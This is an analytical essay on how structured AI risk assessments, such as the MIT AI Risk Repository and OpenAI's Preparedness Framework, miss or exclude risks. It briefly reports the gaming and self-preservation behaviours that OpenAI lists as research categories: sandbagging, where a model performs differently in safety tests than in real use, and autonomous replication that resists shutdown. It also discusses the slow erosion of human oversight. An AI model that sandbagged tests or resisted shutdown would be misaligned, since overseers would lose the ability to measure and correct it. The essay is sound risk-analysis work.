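# What Structured AI Risk Assessments Leave Out

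## How structured risk assessments work and how items drop out

In a structured risk assessment, assessors fix the form of the answer before they work out what could go wrong with a technology, a power plant or a country, and what to do about it. They may fix a set of categories, a pair of scales for likelihood and harm, or a list of test results that trigger action. Nuclear regulators and emergency planners have long worked this way. AI developers adopted the approach more recently, and twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A fixed form makes risks easier to compare, but it also favours the risks that fit it. Others can be left out at several stages, sometimes without anyone deciding that they should be.

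### Three tools

A risk taxonomy is a fixed set of categories into which assessors sort risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built one from earlier classifications of AI risk. By March 2025 they had gathered 65 of these and sorted the 1,612 risks in them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For example, if a chatbot repeats a patient's home address from its training data, that goes under privacy and security, in the subdomain for leaked or inferred personal information. A second scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it came before or after release.

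A scenario matrix is a grid of possible futures. Planners choose a few large uncertainties, usually two, and write a short story for each combination of outcomes. For example, one axis could be whether AI progress to 2030 is slow or fast, and the other whether governments agree on common rules. That gives four futures, and the planners ask what could go wrong in each. Bengio and colleagues treat three paths for AI progress as plausible (a slowdown or plateau, continuation at the present rate, and a dramatic acceleration), so a grid with only slow and fast progress leaves one out.

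The third tool is a list of capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them in three areas, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help towards making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. The threshold is based on a threat model, a description of who or what could cause the harm and by which steps. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious AI risks. In August,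 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Organisations have good reasons to constrain themselves in this way. The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could strike the country, contains 95 risks, from flooding to disruption of the criminal justice system. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that planners can compare these risks because assessors score them all on the same scales. Slattery and colleagues raised a related problem in AI, where different classifications used the same word, such as "privacy", to mean different things.

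A list that a company publishes in advance also gives outsiders a standard to hold it to. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to disclosing what it tested in each Tracked Category and why it decided to release, though it may redact or summarise this information. A fixed list also saves time. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests, checked by slower expert studies, partly because it now releases more often. A team that releases often cannot work out from scratch each time what might go wrong. An unstructured discussion would miss risks too, and would leave less of a record of which ones.

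### From a long list to a decision

Official guidance varies in how it divides up risk assessment. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* has five steps, from setting the context to treating the risk, while Bengio and colleagues describe four components. A finer division into identifying, sorting, screening, measuring, combining and deciding makes it easier to see where a risk can drop out.

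Assessors identify risks by consulting experts, building threat models, making forecasts and paying outsiders to report flaws, then list what they find. A risk that none of these people think of never gets on the list, and the later steps mostly deal with risks already on it. Lists differ a good deal. No document that Slattery and colleagues examined mentioned all 24 of their risk subdomains; the fullest mentioned 19, and the average was eight. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since a paper about fairness doesn't need to cover bioweapons. Still, an organisation that used a typical document as its starting list would begin without two thirds of the subdomains.

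Assessors next sort the risks into categories, and some risks may not fit any of them. Assessors then put such a risk in the nearest category, split it among several, or use a residual category such as "other". When Slattery and colleagues found a risk that did not fit their draft scheme, they changed the scheme. A company filling in somebody else's template may not be able to do that, and people are then likely to interpret the risk according to the category it was put in.

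Assessors deliberately drop some risks during screening. A screening criterion is a rule that decides whether a listed risk gets further analysis, and nuclear engineers have unusually explicit ones. The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards* (2018) gives the usual rules. Analysts can drop a hazard that cannot reach the plant, such as a tsunami at a site far inland, one that develops slowly and leaves enough time and resources to deal with its effects, or one that the definition of another hazard already covers. Under an American standard, they can also drop a hazard if a demonstrably conservative calculation puts the frequency of core damage from it below one in a million per year. The same standard requires engineers to walk round the plant and its surroundings to confirm the grounds for dropping a hazard. EPRI's *Methods/Screening and Prioritization*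 describes a procedure for the power industry in which analysts start from a catalogue of at least 68 hazards and produce, among other things, a basic exclusion record, which lists the hazards they dropped and why.

Some risks pass screening and are listed, but have no test results yet. OpenAI measures its Tracked Categories at every deployment the framework covers. It also lists Research Categories, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet its criteria for tracking. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model's results on a safety test differ significantly from its performance in real conditions. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for measuring these abilities later.

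The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a July 2025 study of long-term dangers, lists 26 risks, but its chapters cover only 25. The missing one is the use of end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The government marked it with an asterisk and a note that the analysis was under review. Similarly, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says that models of accident risk at nuclear power plants typically leave out the effects of ageing and of organisational factors, and that there is no agreed way to include them.

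Assessors then combine their results, and may plot them on a risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by likelihood and severity. They often merge similar risks to keep the list short, so one entry stands for several. OpenAI, for example, treats biological and chemical weapons as a single category. It says it will build safeguards against both, but it prioritizes the biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats capable of more harm. A model with unusual skill in chemistry and moderate skill in biology could therefore get a reassuring result, although the approach is a defensible use of scarce testing time. Nuclear analysts also show some caution about merging. The NEA notes that in recent US licensing applications, they do not drop a hazard solely because another one covers it.

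Finally, someone decides what to do, usually from a summary. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group receives a report of the test results, with any observations that affect how to read them. If the automated tests stayed below their preset levels, the group may recommend no further action. It can also consider other evidence, since the framework calls for judgement on all that is available, and it can ask for deeper study. But if a risk has no test, the group has no result to question. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a result as evidence of safety. Red teams, the groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or money, so a clean report does not show that the risk is low.

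### Omission, exclusion and scope

A risk can be missing from an assessment because nobody listed it (an omission) or because assessors considered it and left it out, with or without a stated reason (an exclusion). The NRC makes nearly the same distinction for nuclear plants, between contributors to risk that analysts know about but have not put in the model and contributors that nobody knows about.

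The distinction between known and unknown gaps matters because the remedies differ. For a known gap, engineers can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the missing hazard and see whether it would change the decision. They can't estimate a hazard they haven't identified, so for unknown gaps the NRC relies on measures such as safety margins. Items lost in sorting and merging are harder to classify, because the assessors did consider them and may believe they are still in the assessment.

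A deliberate limit of scope differs from both because another process handles the risk. The UK Government puts acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, in the National Risk Register. It puts chronic risks, such as climate change and the evolving impact of AI, in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, because estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, lasting problems. Officials responsible for entries in the register must also show how chronic risks contribute to acute events. OpenAI made a looser arrangement when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. It said it would address the problem through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capability. They left out bias, privacy, copyright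 and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had addressed, and presented their work as a complement to broader assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

Such a limit is truly a limit of scope only if the other process exists and covers the risk in question. This can change over time, as it did in the UK. The UK Government limited its 2023 register to acute risks and acknowledged that serious chronic risks fell outside it. It describes its July 2025 analysis as its first bespoke assessment of medium- and long-term risks, so for the two years in between, no published counterpart to the register covered chronic risks.

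### A risk with no attacker and no date

Suppose someone proposes adding this risk to an AI risk assessment: people slowly lose the ability to check AI systems' work. For example, an engineering firm hands most of its structural calculations to an AI system. Senior engineers review the output a little less closely each year because they rarely find a mistake, and junior engineers never learn to do the calculations themselves. After the senior engineers retire, reviewers still sign every drawing, but nobody at the firm can spot a wrong one. In this scenario, the same thing happens at laboratories, ministries and auditors over fifteen years. The risk has no attacker, no single date and no agreed test. Whatever its likelihood, this hypothetical risk is a useful example because those features make it awkward to fit into a structured assessment.

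The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues would split the item across four categories. Part of it belongs under overreliance on AI, and part under loss of human agency, where the description mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Another part belongs under governance failure, which includes oversight that cannot keep pace with AI, and the last under lack of transparency, which covers the inability to find and correct errors. Each category is reasonable but slightly misrepresents the item. Overreliance suggests that users trust the system too much, whereas the engineers in the example might distrust it thoroughly and still be unable to check it. Lack of transparency attributes the problem to the machine's opacity, when in this case people have lost the skills they need. An assessor who scored the four categories separately might rate each as a moderate problem and miss that together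 they form a larger one.

The item drops out of the invented scenario matrix for a different reason. People could lose the ability to check AI work in all four futures, perhaps sooner where progress is fast. The grid is meant to show how the futures differ, so a trend common to all of them is easy to treat as background. A careful planner could write it into each story, or make it an axis in place of one of the other two uncertainties.

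A list of capability thresholds is even less likely to capture this risk, because the change happens in people and no model needs to cross a threshold. The closest match in OpenAI's framework is the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which covers the concern that AI research could accelerate until the company's current oversight practices are no longer enough to identify new risks. But the trigger is rapid progress, for example a generation's worth in about four weeks, sustained for several months. A decline in oversight over fifteen years, while models improved at an ordinary pace, would not meet it. The decline would also be hard to add as a separate entry, because OpenAI's criteria require a risk to be measurable and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

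A hurried assessor could use nuclear screening rules to justify dropping this hazard because it develops slowly. But the full rule also requires enough time and resources to respond, and responding to this hazard takes people who can tell good work from bad, who are becoming scarce.

Such an item would naturally go to a process made for slow risks, such as the UK's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its AI entry covers biased outputs, disinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs and more. It mentions deskilling once, as something that might make some roles more accessible. It does not name the loss of people's ability to check what AI systems produce, and readers cannot tell whether the assessors considered that risk and left it out or never thought of it.

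## Risk taxonomies and the items that fit no category

A taxonomy's gaps become visible only when someone tries to classify a new item and records the result. Few people who write AI risk lists publish such records. Of the 65 documents behind the 2025 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, 25 do not describe their method in any detail. Slattery and colleagues, who built the repository, recorded which risks did not fit their draft schemes and what they changed in response, so their paper shows in unusual detail how a taxonomy is revised to fit difficult items.

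### Building the MIT repository

The team used best-fit framework synthesis, a method it took from Carroll and colleagues (2011, 2013). Researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and assign each item in their collection to one of its categories. They set aside the items that don't fit, look for common themes among them, and then change the framework to fit them by widening a category, adding one or rearranging the structure. They repeat this until the framework covers every item they consider relevant.

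This is faster than inventing categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences how reviewers interpret all the later material. An item that fits an existing category, even badly, is not left over and so never prompts a change to the framework.

To find lists to combine, the team searched research databases in April 2024 and retrieved 17,288 articles. It screened 7,945 of them, using a machine-learning tool to put the articles most likely to be relevant first, and stopped when the tool no longer turned up relevant ones. It did not read the other 9,343. The team also excluded documents that were not in English and those about a single country, industry or category of risk. Citations and experts' suggestions helped it find more documents, and the final set of 43 contained 777 risks.

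The team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind for its subject categories, or domains. Its six areas were discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. One member of the team coded 100 risks against this taxonomy. The most common kinds of risk that fit none of these areas were about AI systems that fail or have security holes, and about competition and weak governance. The team therefore added a seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations, along with several subdomains, including one for race dynamics and one for governance failure. The same person then coded another 100 risks, followed by the remaining 577, and the team revised the scheme after each round.

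Revising a taxonomy can remove detail as well as add it. In the second version, one subdomain was labeled "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning". The final label, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", no longer mentions skills. The description underneath still mentions cognitive enfeeblement, but someone who skims the labels is now less likely to see where a risk such as engineers losing the ability to check a drawing belongs.

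The causal scheme is based on a different source, Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of the ways an AI system could become dangerous. That taxonomy combined two stages (before and after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or from the AI system itself). Slattery and colleagues turned this into three axes, each with two named values and an "Other".

| Axis | Named values, with share of coded risks | Other |
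|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 39%, AI 41% | 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected in pursuing a goal | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35% | 31% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

The MIT AI Risk Repository held 65 documents by spring 2025. Its *Repository Update* (2025) added nine more that December, including papers on robots and on AI systems that do scientific research. In March 2026, Slattery and colleagues reported a total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

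The categories have hardly changed in that time. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) described 23 subdomains in December 2024. The April 2025 version added a 24th, multi-agent risks, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on how organisations control AI systems' identities and access rights.

Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, and the combination can be dangerous even if each system is safe by itself. In one experiment that Slattery and colleagues cite, one driving model had learned American customs for yielding to emergency vehicles and another had learned Indian ones. Both had the goal of clearing a path, but they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. A taxonomy that classifies risks by what is wrong with a given AI system has no good place for this one, because neither model is faulty by itself.

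The subdomain rests largely on one source, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) presented as a case for extending safety research beyond single systems. Slattery and colleagues' original search predates *Multi-Agent Risks*, and they added it later through their continuing consultation with experts. Their rules, applied strictly, might have kept it out, since they had decided to exclude documents about only one category of risk and they coded it as covering just one subdomain. Outside suggestions and some flexibility about the rules did more to get it included than the coding procedure could have.

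The scheme needed only one new subdomain while its contents doubled. The categories may be close to complete at this level of detail, or coders may have become practised at fitting risks into them. The uncoded entries offer limited help in deciding between these explanations. Of the 1,612 risks in the spring 2025 version, the team placed 1,409 in a domain and left out 203, or 13%. In the causal scheme it left out 222, of which 135 gave too little information to code and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. An uncoded entry therefore need not point to a missing category, but 13% is a large enough share to make searching for one worthwhile.

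### What the counts measure

Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) cover more subdomains than any other source document. Their printed total is 19 of the 24, against an average of eight, but the repository paper's coverage table marks 20. The Hammond report's only mark is for multi-agent risks, the newest category, yet its total is zero, so the totals seem to omit that category. The omission barely affects the average, since only three documents mention multi-agent risks. Even by the higher count, Gipiškis and colleagues do not cover unequal performance across groups, the pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, or AI welfare.

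Two documents (3%) mention AI welfare and rights, the rarest subdomain. The next rarest are multi-agent risks (5%), pollution of the information ecosystem (16%), unequal performance across groups (17%) and competitive dynamics (21%). At the other end, 63% mention unfair discrimination.

The ranking changes if one counts risks instead of documents. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of the database, the same share as lack of transparency, which a third of the documents mention. A single detailed report can be enough to give a category that share. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that the repository keeps equivalent risks from different frameworks as separate entries. A risk therefore gains weight each time another author repeats it or divides it more finely. Some of the repetition comes from the same people. Weidinger led three of the documents, and those from 2021 and 2022 cover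 the same 13 subdomains.

These counts therefore measure how often, and in how much detail, general AI risk lists cover a subject. They do not measure importance, and Slattery and colleagues do not claim that they do. The database has no field for likelihood or severity, and the team calls it a catalogue, not an argument for ranking one risk above another. A subject may appear rarely because it is unimportant, new or difficult to study, or because specialists cover it in documents about that subject alone, which the team's rules mostly exclude. The counts also depend on the type of AI that the documents cover. Among the 35 documents that specified a type, 11 dealt with large language models and nine with generative AI, and a list of chatbot risks will naturally include little about how autonomous agents behave in large groups.

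A separate analysis by the MIT AI Risk Repository team found similar gaps outside the research literature. The team had a language model rate how well about 1,000 AI governance documents, mostly proposals from the US government, covered each subdomain. AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again among the least covered, along with economic and cultural devaluation, power centralization and environmental harm. The team warns that the model tended to overstate coverage. Officials also read researchers' lists, so both groups could neglect a subject for the same reason, which makes the agreement between the two collections weaker evidence than if they were independent.

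### Risks without a culprit

Some risks are hard to place in a causal scheme because no person or system is obviously responsible for them. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made this point in a 2019 Lawfare essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*. People commonly sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this draws attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies at that step, such as more careful engineering or penalties for bad users. The chain of causes is often longer, with more places to intervene.

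They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers both how AI can change the situation in which people and governments act and how that situation can shape the way people build and use AI. Nuclear deterrence was one of their examples. Suppose AI makes it much easier to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. A government that depends on those weapons to retaliate may start to fear a first strike and put its forces on higher alert. War has become more likely, even though the software works as designed and analysts use it for its proper purpose.

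As an example in the opposite direction, Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's engineers had disabled the car's emergency braking, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe connected choices of that sort to the pressure to keep up with rival companies. An assessor who files the crash under "accident" is right, but may never ask about that pressure.

A sceptic could object that nearly every accident has structural causes if traced back far enough, so a "structural" category would either absorb the other two or collect vague worries. This seems correct if the categories are meant to be exclusive, since the Uber crash would belong in two of them. The objection is weaker if assessors instead ask about structural causes for every entry and also look for harms that involve neither an accident nor misuse. The remaining practical difficulty is deciding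 who is responsible for structural risks. A company can fix its brakes or ban a user, but no company can fix an arms race by itself, and a risk that none of the assessors can act on is easy to leave off the list.

The MIT repository classifies structural risk well by domain but poorly by cause. Its domains include competitive dynamics, governance failure and power centralization, and the team added the first two because some risks fit no existing category. The causal scheme classifies risks by who caused them and whether they did so intentionally. Coders marked 42% of competitive dynamics risks as intentional and 42% as unintentional, which is roughly what one would expect when each company means to go fast and none means to make the whole field less safe. For loss of human agency and autonomy, the most common classification was "Other" for both entity and intent, at 32%.

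### What "other" hides

Every working classification needs a category for items that fit nowhere else. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined how these residual categories work, using among other cases the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death. They saw a use for labels such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified", which let a doctor who is unsure say so instead of giving a precise but false answer. But a doctor in a hurry can use the same labels, and the total then mixes rare diseases, doubtful diagnoses and hurried entries. If a new disease begins to appear among these deaths, the tables show at most a slightly larger "other", and there are no separate figures to support giving the disease its own category.

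The repository's causal scheme shows how a residual category of this kind can form. In their first working version, Slattery and colleagues had separate codes for risks with both kinds of cause, for unclear descriptions, and for risks that came from the environment without any intentional actor. During coding they noticed that one label mixed vague descriptions with risks that clearly came from something other than people or AI (one paper mentioned aliens), and they proposed separating the two. In the next round they merged everything back into a single "Other". They reasoned, sensibly, that most clearly described risks fell under one of the two named values and that three values per axis made a simpler scheme.

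"Other" now has several meanings. On the intent axis, it covers both a privacy breach that could be deliberate or accidental and a risk whose author never mentioned intent. An organisation needs precautions against both theft and mistakes in the first case, and a better description of the risk in the second. A user who sees only that 31% of risks are "Other" cannot tell how many need each response. "Other" also includes Yampolskiy's "environment", the code closest to a structural cause.

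The loss can be recovered here because the database keeps the wording of each risk and the page it came from, so anyone can re-sort the "Other" entries. A company risk register that stores only a category code would not allow that.

A named category can also become a residual one. The repository's seventh domain originally held technical failures that did not fit Weidinger's list. It now contains 26% of all the risks, more than any other domain, and ranges from unreliable software to the rights of sentient machines. Because the domain has a name of its own, readers of the totals would not recognize it as a residual category.

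### Three tests for missing categories

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for gaps in lists of risks by comparing them with independently made materials. Each study used different materials, and their results differ considerably, mostly because they could detect different things.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers describe in their models with the risks researchers list and with what goes wrong in practice. The developers' descriptions came from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, usually with a descriptive page called a model card. In July 2024 it had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and in most of those the developer had left the template's request for information unanswered. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, which came to 2,863 different risks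 after the team removed duplicates. The researchers' list was an earlier version of the MIT repository, with 967 risks. The real events were the 869 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI.

They then sorted all three collections into the repository's seven domains. Developers concentrated on discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions, 27% of incidents) and on system failures (37% of mentions, 24% of incidents). The other five domains compare as follows.

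| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook misuse and misinformation. The evidence on misuse is strong for developers but weaker for researchers, because people coded the repository while a language model coded the incidents. When the team tested the model on the repository, its labels differed from the human coders' on 17% of risks, most often because it labeled as misuse a risk that people had put in another category. That tendency could explain part of the gap of five percentage points between the incidents and the repository.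 The result for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation looks more reliable, since they make up 15% of incidents but about 5% of the risks in the later, larger version of the repository.

The comparison can show that a group gives a subject little attention relative to the news, but not how much attention the subject should get. Journalists report a deepfake scam the week it happens but may never report a slow decline in job quality, and Rao and colleagues themselves interpret researchers' interest in slow social harms as foresight. Because the comparison starts with seven fixed domains, it also cannot identify an eighth.

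They came across a missing category anyway, through a side experiment. They also classified the developers' risks with DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no category for system failures, and told the language model to pick the most suitable category for each risk. The model put risks about unreliable models under representation and toxicity, which grew to more than 62% of the total. The size of that category was the only sign that another was missing. A reader who saw only this result would conclude that developers worry about offensive content and bias above almost everything else.

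The MIT team's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which draws on 831 measures from 13 published frameworks, had a comparable gap. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) compared it with what organisations did after real incidents, and added four categories to the original four, along with nine subcategories. Real cases can evidently reveal responses that a synthesis of published frameworks does not contain.

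In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues tried to identify risks before they caused incidents. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if an AI agent did each task or helped with it. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The team added 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures from a live test of AI agents, and extended an existing taxonomy until it covered all the scenarios, incidents and failures. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories.

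They then looked for each of the 15 in ten established classifications, including the MIT repository, and recorded a full match, a partial match or no match. Nine of the ten had a full match for discriminatory outcomes, and seven had one for physical risks. None had a full match for operational failures, which eight lacked entirely, or for strategic failures, which seven lacked entirely. Only two fully covered erroneous actions, in which an agent misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. Erroneous actions were the largest category in the team's own collection, with 30.6% of scenarios.

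These gaps are real in that a manager looking for "operational failures" would find no entry in most of the ten lists. But La Malfa and colleagues chose the standard of comparison and judged the matches, and the lists they examined were mostly for other purposes. Someone concerned with harm to the public may not want a category for a company's lost productivity. A list can also include a risk under another description, so the test detects missing labels more reliably than missing risks. For example, if an agent schedules a factory's maintenance badly and stops production, the failure could fall under the repository's category for lack of capability or robustness, which names the cause, while La Malfa and colleagues would name the consequence.

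The team's usability study gives better evidence that labels matter. Twenty-six workers each classified five scenarios with three taxonomies, and could answer "no good fit". With every taxonomy, they found a category at least 96% of the time. Yet with the MIT scheme, 52% of their choices went to one category, the seventh domain, on system safety, failures and limitations. Counting only the rejections would have made the scheme look nearly perfect for the job. The study was about AI agents, but the version of the MIT scheme it used had 23 subdomains, which suggests that it predated the addition of multi-agent risks.

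One of the study's 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from real incidents, and none of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it. The method may have missed these risks because the prompts began with individual job tasks, or because of the model, and a stronger model might do better. For the same reason, the share of scenarios in a category doesn't measure how often the risk occurs at work. The method did produce many slow risks that incident databases tend to miss. In 17% of scenarios, workers stopped questioning or independently judging what the agent produced, much like the engineering firm whose reviewers sign drawings they can no longer check.

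Jaworski and Sutton (2026) report the most reassuring result in *The AI Risk Observatory*. They used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies for statements about AI, and wrote their own list of ten risk categories, including cybersecurity, regulation, workforce and national security. To test the list, they gave a model 100 passages about AI risk without it and let the model invent labels. The model classified 96 of the passages and produced 107 labels. Jaworski and Sutton merged these by hand into broad themes, all of which fell within their ten categories.

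An open-ended test like this can in principle find an unforeseen category, which a test with fixed categories cannot. Its weak point is the merging step, when an odd label is most likely to be absorbed into a familiar theme. The people who reduced the 107 labels to a few themes had already written the ten categories. How to apply the categories is also uncertain. On a separate set of passages, Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's risk labels with those of a single human annotator, dividing the number of labels both chose by the number either chose. The average was 0.33. For example, if the annotator chose cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and workforce, the score would be one third. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the disagreement to the model adding extra labels, which were often valid, but categories this loosely defined can fit almost anything.

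The sample was also small. If one passage in a hundred concerned something outside the ten categories, a random sample of 96 would include no such passage about 38% of the time. The passages also came from companies writing for investors, often in general terms. Of the 2025 reports, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so with specific mechanisms and controls. The result supports the modest claim that ten categories are enough for most of what UK companies currently say about AI risk.

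The categories a risk taxonomy needs can change within a few years. In 2020, one report in the collection mentioned AI-generated misinformation or deepfakes as a risk. By 2025, 162 did. If Jaworski and Sutton had drawn their hundred passages from the 2020 reports, they would probably have seen no need for a category covering that risk.

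## Capability threshold lists and the risks that fail their entry criteria

A list of capability thresholds is short by design, unlike a risk taxonomy, which should cover every risk. Each entry on the list comes with demanding commitments, such as holding back a model until safeguards are ready, and a developer could not keep such commitments for every harm AI might do. The developer therefore needs a rule for what to include, and deliberately leaves most risks out. OpenAI has published its rule, so outsiders can work out what kinds of risk its list must leave out.

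### Five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Each criterion has a short definition, which is usually stricter than its name suggests but in one case is much looser.

A risk counts as plausible only if someone can identify a causal pathway from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to severe harm. This is a reasonable requirement before a company spends money on safeguards, but the newest kinds of AI system tend to have the least studied pathways. In 2025, OpenAI left two abilities off its tracked list because it considered their threat models too immature. One is long-range autonomy, in which a model carries out a long series of actions without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a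 model survives, copies itself and gathers resources.

A risk is measurable if tests of a model's abilities "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This criterion excludes risks that depend mainly on what people do around the model. If doctors stop checking an AI system's diagnoses, for instance, the danger grows even though the system's test results stay the same. The criterion also excludes risks that a private company cannot properly study. Nuclear and radiological weapons are surely severe enough to track, but OpenAI took them off the tracked list in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, so measurement was not the only reason.

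OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition excludes smaller disasters and harms that aren't measured in casualties or money. A stolen election, for example, might kill no one and do little economic damage. OpenAI cites the definition to explain why persuasion does not meet its criteria. The blogger thezvi rejected that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

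The "net new" criterion is looser than the others. An outcome counts as new if people could not already achieve it with the tools of about 2021, which OpenAI says includes achieving it at that scale, at that cost, or by that kind of attacker. A known crime that AI makes a hundred times cheaper would meet this criterion. The criterion mostly excludes harms that would happen to the same extent without AI. The fixed date is a strength because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's tools, a long series of small advances might never count as new.

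Finally, people must feel the harm immediately, or it must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. This excludes slow harms that society could still repair. The criterion is sensible because a slow harm leaves time to react, but under it a remedy that is available counts almost the same as one already in use. Cities have known for decades how to replace lead water pipes, yet these pipes still carry many people's drinking water.

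OpenAI has applied these criteria with some flexibility. In the revision that introduced them, it gave AI self-improvement its own Tracked Category and described the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" with consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI does test models' ability to do AI research, but a danger that is hard to track and predict doesn't clearly meet a strict reading of the measurability requirement. OpenAI was probably right to include it. Still, the decision suggests that a risk can be included without clearly meeting every criterion if enough people at the company worry about it, and that a risk without such advocates may well be judged more strictly.

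### What happens when a risk must pass all five

Five criteria can together exclude most candidate risks even if each excludes only a few. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI considers 100 candidate risks, that 80% of them meet each criterion, and that meeting one criterion doesn't change a risk's chance of meeting another. Then only about 33 would meet all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and two thirds would be excluded. OpenAI names only a few of the candidates that failed, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real rates.

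The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the same 20 risks failed every criterion, 80 would survive, and if each criterion removed a different 20, none would. More than 33 probably survive, because the criteria overlap. A risk that builds up slowly across many organisations, for example, tends to have no clear pathway, no good test and no moment at which people feel it. Because of this overlap, the list loses fewer risks, but the ones it loses resemble each other, so the remaining risks are less representative of the original mix than they would be if the losses were random.

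A developer can also choose risks by weighing several factors instead of eliminating those that fail a criterion. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why it chose the risks it assesses. It considers the size and likelihood of the damage, whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies, and whether the scenario makes sense in light of history. Among other factors, it also considers how hard it would be to get early warning, and it sees a stronger case for prevention when warning is harder to get.

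The last factor has nearly the opposite effect to OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. A risk that is hard to see coming could gain priority at Anthropic for the reason that keeps it off OpenAI's list, although a test of a model is different from a warning sign in the world. Anthropic's method has its own drawbacks. Outsiders can dispute whether a risk meets a definition, but they have much less to dispute when a company says that it weighed several factors and reached a view. The comparison with history could also count against dangers that have no precedent, because Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

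### The second list

OpenAI puts some risks that fail its criteria on a second list, which has five Research Categories. It has promised threat models and tests for these risks, and has committed to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes.

| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
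|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests and in real use | Find a way round it, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
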